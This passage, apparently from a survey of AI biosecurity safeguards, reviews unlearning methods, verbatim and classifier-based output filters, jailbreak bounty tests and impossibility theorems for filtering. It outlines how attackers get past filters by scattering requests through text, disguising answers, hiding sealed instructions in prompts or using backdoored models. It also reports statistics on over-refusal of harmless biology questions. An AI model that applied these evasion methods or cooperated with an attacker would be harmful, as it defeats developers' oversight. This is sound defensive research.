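| NPO | 44.8 | 50.3 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 |

Scores below 25% are possible because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Token Inoculation had the best balance of safety and usefulness on all five models tested, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless virology questions.

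The RMU row also shows a weakness in WMDP as a measure of forgetting, because a model can miss the right answer and still reveal part of a procedure. The RMU model's multiple-choice score indicated no remaining knowledge. When it wrote its own answers, 91.2% were wrong, but some of the wrong ones contained usable detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered most directly usable, the share of answers with such detail was 38.7% for RMU and 8.5% for Token Inoculation.

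Typing the marker themselves did not help users get past the refusals. The refusal rate on WMDP questions rose from 86.3% to 88.8%, perhaps because the model had learned to respond to the marker only directly before an answer. But the protection applies only to a hosted service. Someone with the weights has a model that its developer trained to give dangerous answers, a case that Lee, Han and Yun explicitly exclude.

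### What a guarantee would add

A guarantee specifies an adversary, a comparison model and a bound. Differential privacy supplies all three, but approximate unlearning does not.

The adversary is usually whichever attacker the researchers simulated. For example, the attacker in the RepSelect tests did far less training than the one O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Sondej and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RepSelect works, and these recovered less than ordinary training did. That is encouraging, but someone else may design a better attack. Lee, Han and Yun specify their adversary, a user who sees only the model's outputs, but they support their claim with tests rather than a proof.

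Unlearned models are also usually not compared with a model that was never trained on the material. Such a model would give each of the 10,000 possible Corvane settings roughly the same probability. Gradient ascent might push 4719 down to one in a billion and leave the others near one in 10,000. The model would then almost never output the setting, but anyone who could see its probabilities could find it by looking for the number with the unusually low probability, so by Deeb and Roger's definition, unlearning would have removed nothing.

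Two of the 2026 papers prove theorems, but neither limits the probability of a dangerous answer. Sadhu and colleagues prove that a large enough change to a weight survives rounding, but not that the change removes the knowledge. Their software estimates how large the change must be only to within a factor of ten.

Sondej and colleagues prove a result about overlap. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the strengths of the directions in the forget set's gradient, from largest to smallest. If unlearning completely avoids the first k directions, and the attacker's update is a multiple of that same gradient, then the share of the attacker's update that can interfere with the unlearning is

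(σ²_(k+1) + σ²_(k+2) + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

For strengths of 10, 5, 1 and 1, with k = 2, this is 2/127, or 1.6%. A real attacker can choose a different update, and RepSelect weakens the strongest directions without avoiding them completely. Even a small overlap might restore a four-digit number.

A useful theorem would have to cover every attacker within some budget. It could guarantee, for instance, that after any further training on up to a billion tokens that carry no information about the Corvane setting, the model gives 4719 with probability at most 1%. None of these papers proves a theorem of this kind.

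## Output filters

A model may still contain hazardous knowledge after approximate unlearning, so an output filter checks what the model writes before the user receives it. The simplest filters are guaranteed to block only exact copies of the hazardous training text.

### Blocking exact copies

The developer lists every run of n tokens in the protected text. Before the model adds a token to its answer, a program checks whether that token would complete a listed run. If it would, the program sets the token's probability to zero and picks a different token. No answer can then contain a listed run, whatever the prompt. In Emde and colleagues' terms, every text containing a listed run has an atomic certificate of zero, and proving this requires neither a guide model nor a baseline.

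Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter for the Pile, a dataset of about 800 gigabytes of text. They stored the list of token runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed run but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. With runs of 10 tokens, the table took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes once they left out rarer runs, which models seldom memorise. Leaving those out narrows the guarantee, because a hazardous manual may well occur only once in the dataset.

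Even a filter that blocks every six-word run from a hazardous document can let the model reveal the document's content in different words. Suppose the Corvane manual says "Turn the pressure dial to 4719". The filter blocks that sentence, but the model can still write "Set the pressure dial to 4719", because that run isn't in the manual.

Near-copies can also pass a filter that blocks 10-token runs of training text. A model has to change only every tenth token of a 50-token passage, five in all, and the result would still be a near-copy by the definition that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used.

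Models produce close copies of training text even when nobody asks for them. Ippolito and colleagues applied their filter to GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters. The outputs became less similar to the training text, but some were still close copies with altered spelling, punctuation or spacing. Many of these were lists of numbers, which suggests that the filter could also miss close copies of laboratory protocols full of quantities.

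Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with public code. Small changes to a prompt's style got well-known code past the filter, and sometimes an unchanged prompt did too. In a separate test without a filter, a model appeared to have memorised up to twice as many passages when the count included near-copies as well as exact ones.

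### Classifiers for meaning

A filter has to respond to what a text means to catch hazardous knowledge in any wording. Developers mostly use classifiers, models trained to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. A classifier can examine the prompt, the answer, or the activations inside the model while it generates the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) reports that all the companies in this industry group include automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in their safety frameworks.

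*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented system, which Anthropic designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer writes a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes prompts and answers for each category, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. The developer then trains two classifiers on the results, one for prompts and one for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

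Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly every question on a forbidden subject. Participants knew how the system worked and tried to get it to answer ten weapons-related questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). An AI grader compared the answers they obtained with those of a model without safeguards.

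Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, but none answered all ten. When the grader required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant answered more than six questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues think the best reports mainly exploited the grader, for instance with long answers that happened to match many items on its checklist.

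They also describe a simple model of how useful partial success is. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a ten-step procedure, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and ignores repeated attempts. The reduction also doesn't apply to a secret like the Corvane setting, which a single answer can reveal.

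The test also exposed a software error. For a time, participants could receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, enough to state a short fact many times. A proof about the classifier alone would not have covered this error.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was not usable as a product. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, stopped 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 95% is an average over a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can drop the methods that fail and keep using one that works.

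### The 2026 system

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in this design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had scattered a request through harmless text, and they had made the model disguise its answers so that the answers made sense only alongside the prompt. Such tricks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one trick and to 49% under another. The difference between those scores suggests that other disguises might reduce the model's capability less.

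The new system has an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the prompt. This is more robust but expensive, so a cheap check screens all traffic and passes on only the suspicious part. In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe on the model's own activations. If h is the list of activations for the latest token, the probe computes

score = w · h + b,

where training sets the weights w and the number b. Averaging the score over several tokens keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer. Since the model computes h anyway, the probe is nearly free. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the program then combines the two scores. The combination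 works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four versions. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the test's target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Compute (older system = 100) | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
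| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the version with the probe, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight target questions. The saving in compute is impressive, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because a system that failed as often as the older one would still have a 12% chance of failing at most once in 198,000 attempts.

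The third row also shows that a test can miss a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What legitimate users lose

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the filter blocks about one request in 2,000. Refusals are unevenly distributed across users, because most people never ask about anything close to a weapon. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) estimates from Anthropic's usage data that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens. If every refusal fell on those queries, the filter would block about 6% of them. The true share is probably lower, since the filter also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, but a virologist would still be refused far more often than the average user.

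*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them for the general public, including 249 about catastrophic harm and 149 about legitimate research that someone could misuse. They should answer the other 144, which include ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky subjects. The researchers sent each prompt to each of 52 models ten times and counted a block by the company's filter as a refusal.

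Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the most of any model, but also 23.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% and 21.3%, respectively. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. The two Claude models' mistakes were concentrated in questions close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so they would rarely refuse a student asking about cell division but might refuse one asking about the history of bioweapons.

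Stricter filtering doesn't always reduce answers to harmless prompts this much. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, its refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate of answering harmless ones had changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all the refusals now came from a filter outside the model. Over the same weeks, the refusal rate of GPT-5.5 fell by 15 points and that of Grok 4.20 by 12. These scores therefore describe each service only as it was on the date of the test.

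The benchmark also revealed a gap in the safeguards' coverage. On one catastrophic topic, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, most models answered every prompt, and even the four most cautious models answered up to 83% of them. A classifier can perform very well on average and still miss an entire subject that its developer didn't specify or train it on.

BioTIER uses direct questions rather than jailbreaks, so it can't measure how well a filter resists an attacker. It also doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so it can't measure how much they would help an attacker.

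### Wider access for verified users

Wybitul argues that no filter can decide the hardest cases from the text alone, because the same question may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Wybitul proposes refusing such questions by default and letting people unlock particular categories. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, might be enough for gene-editing protocols, while details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate.

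A credential could help a service distinguish a repair technician from a saboteur, which the mechanisms in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* could not do. But it is only partial evidence, since an attacker might steal a credential or hold one legitimately.

BioTIER's categories suit the same policy. Verified researchers would get answers to the 149 research prompts, but almost no one would get answers to the 249 most dangerous prompts. A classifier still has to sort requests into the right categories. Wybitul suggests storing knowledge of each category in a separate part of the model and checking which part becomes active. This idea was untested in 2025 and resembles the removable modules that Roland and colleagues built in 2026.

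The proposal links people's real identities to sensitive questions and shuts out researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates. The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification among experimental or proposed safeguards and notes that reliable checks can be complex.

### Undecidability and hidden codes

Some theorems rule out perfect filters altogether. Their practical force depends on their premises.

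Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. If being malicious is such a property, no filter can always tell whether code is malicious.

The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires the filter to be right about every program. A developer can relax this requirement by refusing any program that the filter can't verify, which prevents dangerous mistakes but rejects much harmless code. Predicting the behaviour of unfamiliar code is still hard in practice, as decades of virus detection have shown. The result is less relevant to a laboratory procedure written in plain English.

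Their second theorem applies to outputs of limited length. It has four premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes.
2. The user may know how to decode the result, and the filter has no way to know which code the user has in mind.
3. A dangerous text in code is still dangerous if the recipient can decode it.
4. The filter has only the answer to go on.

For any harmless text, such as a train timetable, some code turns the Corvane manual into that text. The filter can't rule out that code, so it has to block the timetable. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must allow either everything or nothing.

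The third premise is reasonable. The first was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes following complicated codes, but it becomes more plausible as models improve and use tools that run programs. The second is true, but in the theorem a remote possibility counts the same as a certainty. Almost all timetables contain no coded message, so a developer who tolerates a small risk can let them through.

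The fourth premise fails for an exchange classifier because it also receives the prompt, where the user would normally have to describe the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this theorem doesn't cover filters that examine the prompt and answer together, and they don't consider methods that use a model's activations. They add that a user can assemble forbidden content from separately permitted answers, which no filter on single outputs prevents.

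### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that some models have no efficient prompt filter. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. An attacker seals a harmful request and hides it in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

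| Premise | Does it hold in practice? |
|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Probably, though nobody has proved it |
| Harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message | Yes, for a general chatbot |
| The filter uses far less computation than the model | Usually, to keep costs down |
| The filter has no access to the model's internals | Yes for an outside filter, no for a probe |
| The model opens the puzzle and obeys the message | Only if someone builds it to |

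The last premise is the hardest to meet. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. They cite a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical until it was used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The theorem is most relevant to a model from an untrusted source, which might contain a backdoor.

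Two variants drop the limit on the filter's speed and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, which is roughly any practical filter. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker encrypts the request with the model's public key. Both require the model to cooperate with the attacker, so they describe sabotage better than ordinary misuse.

A further theorem is that, for every model, there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's safe answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem assumes that harm is difficult to recognise. This is plausible for one of the paper's examples, a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, but less so for a known weapons protocol, which an expert could identify. A filter can easily catch a secret number such as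 4719 in plain digits if its developer gives it the number, but the filter then contains the secret.

These theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model. They don't establish how often a particular filter fails on a particular model. The bounty tests are a better guide to that, although they miss some failures.

### Filters in late 2026

Developers are still struggling with both kinds of error. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In November, the company's chief executive argued that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them, and proposed legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, among other things (Amodei, 2026,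 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Many models still answer dangerous questions. Reflection AI reported in November that Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, which was the second-highest score among the 13 models it compared.

Filters offer no protection once a developer releases the weights. A classifier is a separate program, and someone who downloads the model has no reason to run it. The same is true of a probe, even though it uses the model's own activations. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but further training can remove those refusals. In the BioTIER tests, GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate of the models with public weights, but it refused only 47.1% of the dangerous prompts.

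Open-weight models also weaken the protection that filters on closed models provide. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the capability gap between closed and open-weight models at around four months. If a capable open-weight model answers hazardous requests without restriction, a filter on a closed model may delay a determined person by little more than that.
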